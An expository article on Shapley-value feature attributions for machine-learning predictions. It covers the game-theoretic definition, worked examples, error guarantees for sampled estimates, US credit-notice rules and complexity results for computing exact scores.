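# Shapley-value explanations without quality guarantees: how approximate feature scores can differ from what drives a model's decision

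## Shapley values and how they became feature scores

A Shapley-value explanation explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a positive or negative number. The numbers add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. The rule for calculating them comes from game theory, where economists use it to divide what a group has earned together. The software package SHAP brought the rule into everyday use in machine learning. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, link the demand for such explanations partly to law, citing the "right to explanation" in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the adverse action notices under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

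A Shapley feature score can mislead in three ways. The software usually estimates the score, and the estimate may be inaccurate. The quantity it estimates depends on a choice that the user may never have seen. Even an exact score may not mean what a reader thinks it means. Telling these problems apart requires understanding how the exact score is defined, so the definition comes first.

### Models, features and feature attributions

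A model here is a function that takes a list of values, one for each feature, and returns a number or a class. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines it formally as a set of features, a range of possible values for each, and a function that assigns an output to every combination of those values. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's income, existing debt and years in their current job, and return the probability that they will repay. The instance is the single input whose prediction someone wants explained, such as one applicant's income, debt and years in the job.

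A feature attribution is an explanation that gives every feature a number meant to express its importance for a particular prediction. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. The model puts her chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex has a large positive number and accounts for the whole increase. Her third-class ticket has a negative number, and her being an adult has a barely negative one. Another passenger would have different numbers under the same model.

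A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so a feature's attribution is easy to compute: multiply its coefficient by its value. Chen and colleagues point out that this product measures the feature against a value of zero, which may be an arbitrary reference point. For example, if the model codes sex as 0 or 1, someone has to choose which sex gets the 0. Tree ensembles and neural networks don't have a single coefficient for each feature, so this calculation isn't available for them.

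Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the output moves can miss the influence of redundant features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko show with a small example. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still 1 because the second value settles it, and the same is true if only the second is hidden. By this test neither value matters, although with both hidden the result would be 1 only three times in four. They concluded that one has to look at every subset of the features, and game theory already had a rule for combining the results from all those subsets into one number per feature.

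### Sharing out the worth of a game

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of them. A subset is called a coalition, and v is called the characteristic function or value function. The number v(S) is what coalition S can achieve by itself, and v of the empty coalition is 0. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. The question is how to divide the profit among the employees on a day when they all work.

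What employee i adds to a group S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), her marginal contribution. It varies with the group: a second electrician adds little where there is already one, and a lot where there is none. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all the groups that do not include her. With n players, and |S| for the size of S:

φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

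The factorials look forbidding, but a second form of the same formula explains them. Let the players enter a room one by one in random order, and credit each with the change in v at the moment of entry. The Shapley value is the average credit over all n! orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders O of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ], where P is the set of players who come before i in O

P equals a particular S exactly when the members of S come first, in any of |S|! orders, followed by i and then the remaining players, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the weight in the first formula is the probability that S is the set of players who come before i.

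Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, applies this to a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a bill. A coalition is worth 1 if it has the votes and 0 if not. Suppose one party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it enters third or fourth. If it enters earlier, the coalition is still short of 51 votes, and if it enters later, the small parties already have a majority. It enters third or fourth in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the other five get 2/15 each. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties hold 48 seats each and four hold one seat each. The one-seat parties get 0.1 each, ten times their share of the seats, because the two big parties need them. A Shapley value can therefore be far from any simple measure of size.

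Plenty of other averages are possible. The case for this one goes back to Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, who deduced it from a short list of requirements. In the form that most later texts use, there are four:

- Efficiency. The payments add up to v(N), so the players share out everything and no more.
- Symmetry. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, the two players get the same.
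- Additivity. If one game is the sum of two others, coalition by coalition, each player's payment in it is the sum of the payments in those two.
- Null player. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, player i gets nothing.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four, and it is the formula above. (Shapley himself counted three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Shapley value*, gives his version, in which the efficiency axiom applies to any set of players that carries the whole worth of the game. Players outside such a set contribute nothing, so the null-player condition is already inside it.)

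Of the four axioms, Serrano regards additivity as the one with the least moral content, a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with a single condition: if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payment must be at least as large too. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this condition leads to the same formula. Readers who find additivity arbitrary can therefore use Young's derivation instead, as SHAP's inventors later did.

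All of this concerns fair division. Serrano presents the Shapley value as a normative answer to what players should receive, given what they contribute. Someone explaining a prediction wants a description of what the model did, and the theorem does not establish that fair shares provide one.

### How a prediction becomes a game

Features can be the players, but a model does not come with a function v, because it needs a value for every feature to produce an output. As Chen and colleagues write, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default". Someone has to decide what the model's output would be if only some of the features were available.

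The standard answer is an average. For a model f and a given instance,

v(S) = E[ f(x) | the features in S have the instance's values ]

The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S are held at the instance's values and the others vary. It equals the model's average over all inputs when S is empty, and the prediction for the instance when S contains every feature. A feature's exact score is its Shapley value for a stated v, computed without sampling.

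In game theory, the empty coalition must be worth 0, but here its value is the model's average output, which is rarely 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore subtract the average from every coalition's value. This does not change the scores, because the formula uses only differences between coalition values. Efficiency then means, as in SHAP, that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. The other axioms also carry over. Two features that always shift the average output by the same amount get equal scores, and a feature that never shifts it gets 0. If a model adds the outputs of two smaller models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

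"Let the others vary" doesn't specify which values the absent features take or how often, and different choices give different scores. The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle this, because it singles out one way of dividing v only after someone has chosen v. Shapley stated that his theory inherited an assumption from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, that the characteristic function represents the game adequately. Feature scores computed with his formula rely on the same assumption. If two models have the same coalition values for an instance, they get identical scores for it, however differently they arrive at their outputs.

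Shapley published his formula in 1953 without statistical models in mind. In 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied it to linear regression with overlapping inputs, which required training a separate model for every subset of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also relied on retraining in their earlier work, but in 2010 they replaced it with averaging over the absent features of one trained model. They proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values and supplied a sampling method to estimate them. Lundberg and Lee (2016) built on this in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, under the name "expectation Shapley values". In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and released code for it. They observed that six existing methods all explain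 a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the instance, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network. They then showed that, once the treatment of missing features is settled, the Shapley value is the only explanation of this form with three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature gets no credit (missingness), and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context (consistency). Consistency is close to a restatement of Young's condition.

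### The calculation in full for a small model

Take a model with three features, each of which is 0 or 1:

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3

The features are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. The instance is (1, 1, 1), for which the model returns 1 + 2 = 3. On average, x1 contributes 0.5. The product x2·x3 equals 1 only when both features equal 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the term 2·x2·x3 also contributes 0.5 on average. The average output is therefore 1, and the scores must add up to the difference, 3 − 1 = 2.

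Three features form eight coalitions. For each of them, set the features in S to 1 and average over the rest:

| Features in S | Average of x1 | Average of 2·x2·x3 | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Feature 1's score is easy to compute because adding the feature raises the value by 0.5 whichever coalition it joins (1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2 in two places, and 2.5 to 3). The weighted average of these increases is therefore 0.5. This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's result for linear models with independent features, where the score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, which here is 1 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

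Feature 2 depends on company. It adds 0.5 to the empty coalition and 0.5 to {1}, but it adds 1 to {3} and 1 to {1, 3}, since the product is certain to be 1 only when both of its factors are. For three players the formula gives weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 to these coalitions in turn. The exact score is

φ(2) = 1/3 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 1 + 1/3 · 1 = 0.75

Feature 3 plays the same role in the model as feature 2, so by symmetry it also gets 0.75. The total is 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2, as efficiency requires.

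The random-order form gives the same answer. Reveal the features of the instance one at a time, and note how much each raises the average output:

| Order | Gain from feature 1 | Gain from feature 2 | Gain from feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
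| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 2. Whichever of features 2 and 3 comes later collects the larger gain, and the averaging evens this out.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give another way to calculate the 0.75. They split v into the separate effect of each feature and the extra effect of each combination, then divide each extra effect equally among the features involved. Here each feature alone raises the average output by 0.5. Features 2 and 3 together raise it by 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the sum of their separate effects, so each feature's score is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. In "1 OR 1", each value alone raises the chance of a 1 from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. The gain from both together is also 1/4, so the extra effect is −1/4, and each value's score is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, whereas the one-at-a-time test gave both values zero.

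Changing x2 from 1 to 0 in this instance lowers the output from 3 to 1, a drop of 2, even though feature 2's score is 0.75. Changing x1 instead lowers the output by 1. Feature 2 therefore has twice the effect of feature 1 on this input but only one and a half times its score, because the score also averages over cases where x3 is 0 and x2 makes no difference.

### From eight coalitions to 2¹⁰⁰

Three features form eight coalitions, whose values fit in a small table. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so n features form 2ⁿ. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, thirty form about 1.07 billion, and a hundred, which is not unusual for a commercial or medical model, form about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that calculated a million coalition values per second would take about a millisecond for ten features, eighteen minutes for thirty, and 40 quadrillion years for a hundred.

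These figures understate the computation the direct method needs, because each coalition's value is an average over all possible values of the absent features. With thirty yes-or-no features, the empty coalition alone requires averaging over about a billion inputs. Some models, such as linear ones, have a structure that permits a shortcut. For other models, the software evaluates a small sample of the coalitions or orders and reports an estimate.

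## What a quality guarantee for an explanation would say

Suppose a lender runs SHAP on a refused application and the applicant's debt gets a score of −0.12. If that score is an estimate, the exact score could be −0.11 or −0.03, and the lender couldn't tell which from the estimate alone. To rely on the estimate, the lender also needs a statement of how far off it may be.

A guarantee might be that, after m model calls, every score is within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the largest error the user will tolerate, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. If ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05 and the estimated score for debt is −0.12, the exact score is between −0.14 and −0.10, unless this is one of the failed runs, which make up at most one in twenty.

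A guarantee of this kind has four parts: a target (the exact score for a stated value function), a measure of error (the largest gap over all the features), a probability and an amount of computation. The last part matters because evaluating every coalition gives exact scores, but doing so for a hundred features would take 40 quadrillion years. The probability refers to the software's random draws, not to the applicants. If the lender explains 10,000 refusals with a failure probability of δ = 0.05 for each, up to 500 of the explanations can be expected to exceed the error tolerance, and the lender won't know which ones.

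### A guarantee worked out by hand

The model from the previous section, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, is small enough for a direct calculation. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the exact scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The estimate that needs the least computation uses a single random order of the features and credits each feature with the gain from adding it. If the order is 1, 2, 3, the estimated scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

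These scores add up to 2, the difference between the prediction and the average output, even though features 2 and 3 should have equal scores and don't. The sum is correct for every order because each gain is the coalition's value after a feature enters minus its value before. Adding the gains cancels the intermediate values and leaves v(N) − v(∅). Checking the sum therefore gives no evidence that any individual score is accurate.

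Using a single order gives a guarantee, though a poor one. Whichever order the software draws, one of features 2 and 3 gets 0.5 and the other gets 1, so every score is always within 0.25 of the exact score. The scores never all meet a smaller tolerance.

Averaging over more orders makes the scores more accurate. In each random order, feature 2 is equally likely to gain 1 or 0.5. After 20 orders, its average is within 0.1 of 0.75 if it gained 1 in between 6 and 14 of them, which has a probability of about 0.96. Feature 3's error is always the same size in the opposite direction, and feature 1's score is exact from the start. The complete guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 0.95, all three scores are within 0.1 of the exact scores after 20 orders. With 10 orders, the probability is only 0.89.

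Sampling takes more evaluations than the exact calculation in this example. Each order requires two coalition values besides those of the empty and full coalitions, so a program that stores only the empty and full values makes 42 evaluations, while the exact calculation needs 8. Sampling saves evaluations when there are many features. The guarantee also relied on knowing that feature 2's gains are either 0.5 or 1. Nobody knows a real model's gains beforehand, so a general proof has to use weaker information, such as the range of the model's outputs.

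### Which error, and for which features

An additive bound limits the error to a fixed amount. A relative bound limits it to a fraction of the true value. For large scores the additive bound may be the stricter one, but near zero the relative bound is far more demanding:

| Exact score | Additive error of at most 0.02 | Relative error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.675 to 0.825 |
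| 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.009 to 0.011 |
| 0 | −0.02 to 0.02 | exactly 0 |

In the middle row, the additive bound doesn't guarantee even the correct sign, so a feature that raised the output slightly may appear to have lowered it. The relative bound does guarantee the correct sign, and in the last row it also requires the estimate to be exactly zero because the true score is zero. Whether an additive tolerance is useful depends on the size of the scores. If a prediction is 0.3 above the average and the model has a hundred features, the average score is 0.003, and a tolerance of 0.02 is almost seven times that.

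A bound for one feature is also weaker than a bound for all of them. Suppose each of a hundred scores has a 5% chance of falling outside the tolerance. If these failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability among the features. If each score has at most a 0.05% chance of falling outside the tolerance, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent.

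Many users look mainly at which feature comes first. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that the order of the features is what matters to a human decision maker, even if the scores are wrong. A correct order does not guarantee accurate scores. For example, scores of 5, 7.5 and 7.5 would put the features of the small model in the right order but be ten times too large. An error bound of ε on every score settles the order of two features only if their reported scores are more than 2ε apart. Greater precision cannot separate features 2 and 3, because their exact scores are equal.

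### Before the run, after the run and in the limit

The 20-order guarantee is known in advance, so a user can choose the tolerance, look up the number of orders and start the program. But a bound known in advance has to cover the worst model that meets its conditions. A bound calculated after the run can require fewer orders, because it can account for how much the gains varied. Feature 1's gain is 0.5 in every order, so a method that measures this variation may be able to stop early.

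Low variation in a small sample can also be luck. If the software draws three orders, feature 2 has a one-in-four chance of having the same gain in all of them. The estimate is then either 0.5 or 1, and the usual error bar, calculated from the spread of the gains, has zero width, even though the exact score is 0.75. A bound calculated after the run counts as a guarantee only if someone has proved that it contains the exact score with the stated probability, taking such cases into account.

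Convergence is an even weaker guarantee because it doesn't limit the error after any given number of draws. It means only that an estimator's scores approach the exact ones as the number of draws grows indefinitely. Suppose a model computes f = L·x1·x2, where L is a large number. Feature 1 equals 1 half the time, feature 2 equals 1 for only one input in L, and the two are independent. The average output is L · 1/2 · 1/L = 0.5. For the instance (1, 0), the model returns 0, and the exact scores are 0.25 for feature 1 and −0.75 for feature 2.

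A sampling program repeatedly draws a random feature order and a random input that supplies the values of the absent features. Every gain is zero unless the random input has x2 = 1. If L is a million and the program makes 1,000 draws, it has a 99.9% chance of never drawing such an input. In that case, it reports a score of 0 for both features. These scores add up correctly because the sampled inputs also have an average output of 0.

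This estimator converges by the law of large numbers. It is also unbiased, meaning that it equals the exact score on average. But no finite number of draws m works for every L, because the estimator fails 99.9% of the time on a model with L = 1,000·m. A finite-sample bound becomes possible if the model's outputs are limited to a fixed range, as they are when it returns a probability.

A guaranteed method produces an explanation that satisfies a stated property, either always or with a stated probability. A heuristic method has no proven bound on how wrong its explanation may be. The same code can be either. It is a heuristic if the user stops it after 200 draws because time has run out, and no theorem covers that number. It is a guaranteed method if the user takes the number of draws from a theorem that links it to ε and δ, and the model meets the theorem's conditions. A heuristic may still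 be accurate, but often nobody has checked.

### Close to what?

So far the target has been the exact score for a stated value function. Each of the three ways in which a score can mislead raises its own question:

- Is the estimate close to the exact score?
- Did the software score the right game?
- Does the exact score show what mattered to the decision?

An exact calculation eliminates estimation error, but its scores may not answer the user's question. Suppose the software fills in the absent features of f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 from the whole population and correctly calculates scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the three features. But the user wanted a comparison with previous customers, all of whom have x2 = 1. Within that group the model reduces to x1 + 2·x3. If the other two features are distributed as before, the exact scores are 0.5, 0 and 1, so feature 2 drops from joint first place to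 zero.

The reported score's distance from the score the user wanted is therefore the sum of two differences:

reported − wanted = (reported − exact score for the software's game) + (exact score for the software's game − exact score for the user's game)

More sampling shrinks the first difference but doesn't affect the second. In this example, a bound of ε = 0.01 would guarantee that feature 2's score is between 0.74 and 0.76, even though the answer to the user's question is 0. The choice of game depends partly on the user's purpose, which no theorem can settle. If the software documents its value function and background data, the user can check that they are the intended ones.

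Even the right game may not show which features mattered to a decision. If the lender approves an application whenever f is at least 2, approval depends entirely on whether x2 and x3 are both 1, since x1 adds at most 1. Feature 1 never changes the decision, but its exact score is 0.5 because the score explains the value of f, not the approval. Changing the game's output to 1 for approval and 0 for refusal fixes this case, because feature 1 is then a null player and gets a score of 0.

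Huang and Marques-Silva argue that this repair does not work in general. They calculated exact scores for classifiers that output the class directly, and found irrelevant features with non-zero scores and relevant features with a score of zero. They count a feature as irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal sets of features that force the prediction. A guarantee against this would have to link the score to the decision, for example with a proof that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure with that property and concede that it will be hard to compute for complex models. Anyone who rejects their definition of relevance will want a different property.

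### Who has asked for guarantees

Researchers who apply formal logic to explanations insist most on guarantees. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls most work in the field, including SHAP, "non-formal explainability", meaning approaches that don't guarantee the rigor of the explanations they compute. He prefers abductive explanations, each of which is a set of features that forces the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped. This guarantee has a different target, the prediction itself, and it holds with certainty. However, the approach is hard to scale to complex models, which Marques-Silva names as the best-known limitation of formal methods.

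His division differs slightly from the one between heuristic and guaranteed methods. A sampling method with a proven ε and δ is a guaranteed method, although its scores do not identify a set of features that forces the model's decision. Huang and Marques-Silva used algorithms that efficiently calculate exact Shapley scores for certain Boolean circuits, a class that includes binary decision trees. The criticism that popular methods offer no guarantees is fair for estimates without an error bound, but not for every way of computing a Shapley score.

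Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's scores with exact scores and found that the values essentially never matched and the feature rankings almost never did. They concede that the mismatch in values may be unsurprising, since SHAP is meant to show relative importance. Counting mismatches also doesn't measure the size of the errors, which could be negligible. Their exact scores weight every possible input equally, so the comparison isolates estimation error only where SHAP's background data does the same. They conclude that SHAP is a flawed approximation of a flawed concept, which treats the quality of the estimate and the meaning of the exact score as separate problems.

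The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending in the US, has made a similar demand. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. The CFPB stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), also known as Circular 2022-03, that this duty applies however complex the lender's algorithm is. In an endnote, it wrote that after-the-fact explanation methods approximate the model and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

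The endnote doesn't mention Shapley values or set a tolerance, probability or test. The agency was concerned with whether an explanation describes the model accurately, so a lender that had proved only that its estimates were close to the exact Shapley scores would still have had to show that those scores gave the real reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with many other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). The agency said it was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It did not specifically criticize the circular's reasoning, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". In June 2026, the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed the circular as withdrawn.

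Regulation B, which implements the Act, still requires creditors to give reasons, and under the agency's official interpretation those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contained this wording in August 2026, after an amended Regulation B had taken effect on July 21 (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, and none of them removes that duty.

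For a lender that derives its reasons from Shapley scores, these rules make the order of the features more important than their exact scores. The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, but the CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

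The CFPB's interpretation also leaves the choice of comparison open. To select reasons from a credit score, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Someone with a short job history might be far below the first average and level with the second, so the two methods could produce different reasons for the same refusal.

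## Why exact scores are hard to compute and to approximate

For a model with n yes-or-no features, computing the value of a coalition of k features directly requires averaging the model's output over 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs. Doing this for every coalition takes 3ⁿ model calls, which is 27 for the three-feature model and about 206 trillion for a model with thirty features. At a million calls per second, the thirty-feature computation would take about six and a half years.

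A slow method doesn't rule out a fast one. A linear model with independent features has just as many coalitions, yet each of its scores takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Complexity theory studies which problems have such shortcuts, and it sorts them by how the computing time grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
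- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a set of lending rules rejects anyone, since one rejected applicant proves it.
- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many possible applicants the rules reject.
- RP, or randomized polynomial time, contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast program using random draws never gives a false "yes" and finds a true one with a probability of at least 3/4.

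A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP or #P, respectively. Most researchers believe that no such methods exist and that NP is larger than RP, but nobody has proved either. Below, "efficient" means "polynomial-time".

### Scoring and counting

Suppose a model returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and all inputs are equally likely. Its average output is then the fraction of inputs it accepts. Since the scores add up to the prediction minus this average, anyone who has all the scores can work out how many inputs the model accepts. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, write this as

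accepted inputs = 2ⁿ · (prediction − sum of the scores)

For example, the lender approves an application only when x2 and x3 are both 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the exact scores for the decision are 0, 0.375 and 0.375, so the formula gives 8 · (1 − 0.75) = 2. This matches the number of accepted inputs, which are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

Logicians call this task model counting, where a "model" is an input that satisfies a formula. It is #P-hard for logical formulas in general, so computing exact scores for them must be #P-hard too. Rearranging the Shapley formula cannot avoid this difficulty, because the argument depends only on the sum of the scores.

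Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved the converse for independent features. If a program can efficiently compute a model's average output for any choice of feature probabilities, it can also compute the scores efficiently. Their proof uses the fact that a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, so the program needs only one total for each size instead of 2ⁿ separate values.

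We can find those totals by fixing each feature at the instance's value with probability q and otherwise letting it vary as usual. The features remain independent, so the model's average output can be computed as usual with adjusted probabilities. This average is also a weighted average of all the coalition values, with weights that depend on coalition size. Repeating the calculation with enough different values of q gives one equation for each unknown total.

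For feature 2 of f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, this takes three averages. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 adds 2·x3 to the output, so the program needs the totals T0, T1 and T2 of the average of 2·x3 over coalitions of zero, one and two of the other features. The adjusted average is

T0·(1 − q)² + T1·q(1 − q) + T2·q²

Setting q to 0, 1/2 and 1 gives averages of 1, 1.5 and 2, so T0 = 1, T1 = 3 and T2 = 2. Multiplying these by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives 1.5. Since x2 equals 1 half the time, the score is half of that, or 0.75, as before.

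The theorem turns a question about scores into an easier one about averages. Van den Broeck and colleagues use it to show that exact scores are efficient to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees when the features are independent. Computing exact scores is #P-hard for logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid activations and naive Bayes classifiers.

Exact scores can be hard to compute even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. The model computes a weighted sum of the features, called the log-odds, and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that even averaging that probability over all inputs is #P-hard. Because the log-odds are linear, a lender can quickly compute exact scores for them, but those scores don't add up to a difference in the probability of repayment.

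Replacing the Shapley value with another power index from game theory doesn't necessarily avoid the difficulty. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) finds that the equivalence with computing averages also holds for other indices, though some may be easier to compute than the averages.

### An efficient algorithm for some logical circuits

Arenas and colleagues give a more direct algorithm for classifiers written as Boolean circuits, which combine yes-or-no features through AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit must be deterministic, meaning that no input makes more than one branch of an OR gate true, and decomposable, meaning that the branches of an AND gate share no features.

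Their example is a circuit that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result, or lacks one but has a new framework and nice applications. The two branches of the OR can't both be true, because one requires the deep result and the other requires its absence.

The algorithm works upward from the features to the output. At each gate it stores one total for each coalition size: the sum of the gate's average output over all coalitions of that size among the features below it. The two properties make it possible to compute these totals from those of the branches:

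- At a NOT gate, subtract the branch's total from the number of coalitions of that size.
- At an OR gate, add the branches' totals. This is correct because the branches are never true together. If they involve different features, the algorithm first adjusts the totals for the missing ones.
- At an AND gate, multiply the branches' totals, and add up the products for every way of splitting the coalition size between them. This is correct because the branches have no features in common and are therefore independent.

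To score one feature, the algorithm does this once with the feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0, then combines the differences using the Shapley weights. If each arithmetic operation takes constant time, the total time is proportional to the circuit's size times the square of the number of features.

For a paper that follows the guidelines and has a new framework and nice applications but no deep result, the algorithm gives scores of 23/64 for the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing deep result. These add up to 44/64, so the counting formula gives 16 · (1 − 44/64) = 5 accepted inputs, which matches the actual count of four with a deep result and one without.

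A decision tree is a circuit of this kind, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. Each split becomes an OR between "x is 0, and the left subtree accepts" and "x is 1, and the right subtree accepts". If a circuit lacks either property, computing its scores is #P-hard in general. Arenas and colleagues note that some other classifiers, including random forests and binary neural networks, can be converted into suitable circuits. The conversion can require a lot of computation, so it may only move the work to an earlier step.

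### What TreeSHAP computes and why it is fast

TreeSHAP is the SHAP package's algorithm for decision trees and sums of trees, including models built with XGBoost. When the user supplies background data, TreeSHAP takes the absent features' values from each background row in turn, regardless of the present features' values, and averages the model's outputs. Its scores are exact for the value function defined by these averages.

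Its speed comes from the structure of a tree, which allows it to handle each leaf separately. Take one leaf with value w and one background row. The path to the leaf tests only a few features. Let a be the number of these for which only the instance passes the tests, and b the number for which only the background row does. An input that mixes the two reaches the leaf only if it takes all of the first group from the instance and all of the second from the row. (If both fail on some feature, no mixture reaches the leaf, and if both pass, the feature makes no difference.)

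In the random-order form of the Shapley value, a feature in the first group changes the output only if it enters after the rest of its group and before the whole second group. A feature in the second group changes it only if it enters after the whole first group and before the rest of its own. The leaf's contributions to the scores are therefore

- w · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)! for each feature in the first group
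- −w · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each feature in the second group

The algorithm adds these up over the leaves and trees, and averages over the background rows. Its running time grows with the number of leaves, the length of the paths and the number of rows, and it doesn't list the 2ⁿ coalitions.

The term 2·x2·x3 corresponds to a tree with one non-zero leaf, which has w = 2 and requires both features to be 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the contributions are:

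| Background row (x2, x3) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Van den Broeck and colleagues nevertheless object that the algorithm Lundberg and colleagues described in 2020 is incorrect as stated, and that the problem it was meant to solve is #P-hard. Their objection concerns a value function in which the absent features' values depend on the present ones. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, call this version conditional and the version that ignores the present features interventional. They say TreeSHAP typically computes the interventional version, so it could still be exact, but only for interventional scores.

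### How dependence between features makes the problem harder

Conditional scores can be hard to compute even for very simple models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that only returns the value of one feature, such as whether an applicant has a job. Suppose employment influences all the other features, which are otherwise independent of each other. Each of them is then evidence about employment, so each coalition can imply a different probability that the applicant has a job. Even deciding whether employment's score exceeds a given threshold is then NP-hard.

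Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional scores is #P-hard when the distribution is a finite dataset, again even for a model that returns one feature. A program can find any model's average output over the dataset in a single pass, but the scores also need the average over the rows that match the instance on each coalition's features. Being able to compute the average easily therefore makes the scores easy to compute only under conditions such as independence.

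Marzouk and colleagues extend the analysis to more models and value functions. Combined with the earlier results, their findings give this picture:

| Model | Independent features | Dataset, interventional | Dataset, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, sum of trees | Efficient | Efficient | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that returns only a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid activations | Hard | Hard | Hard |

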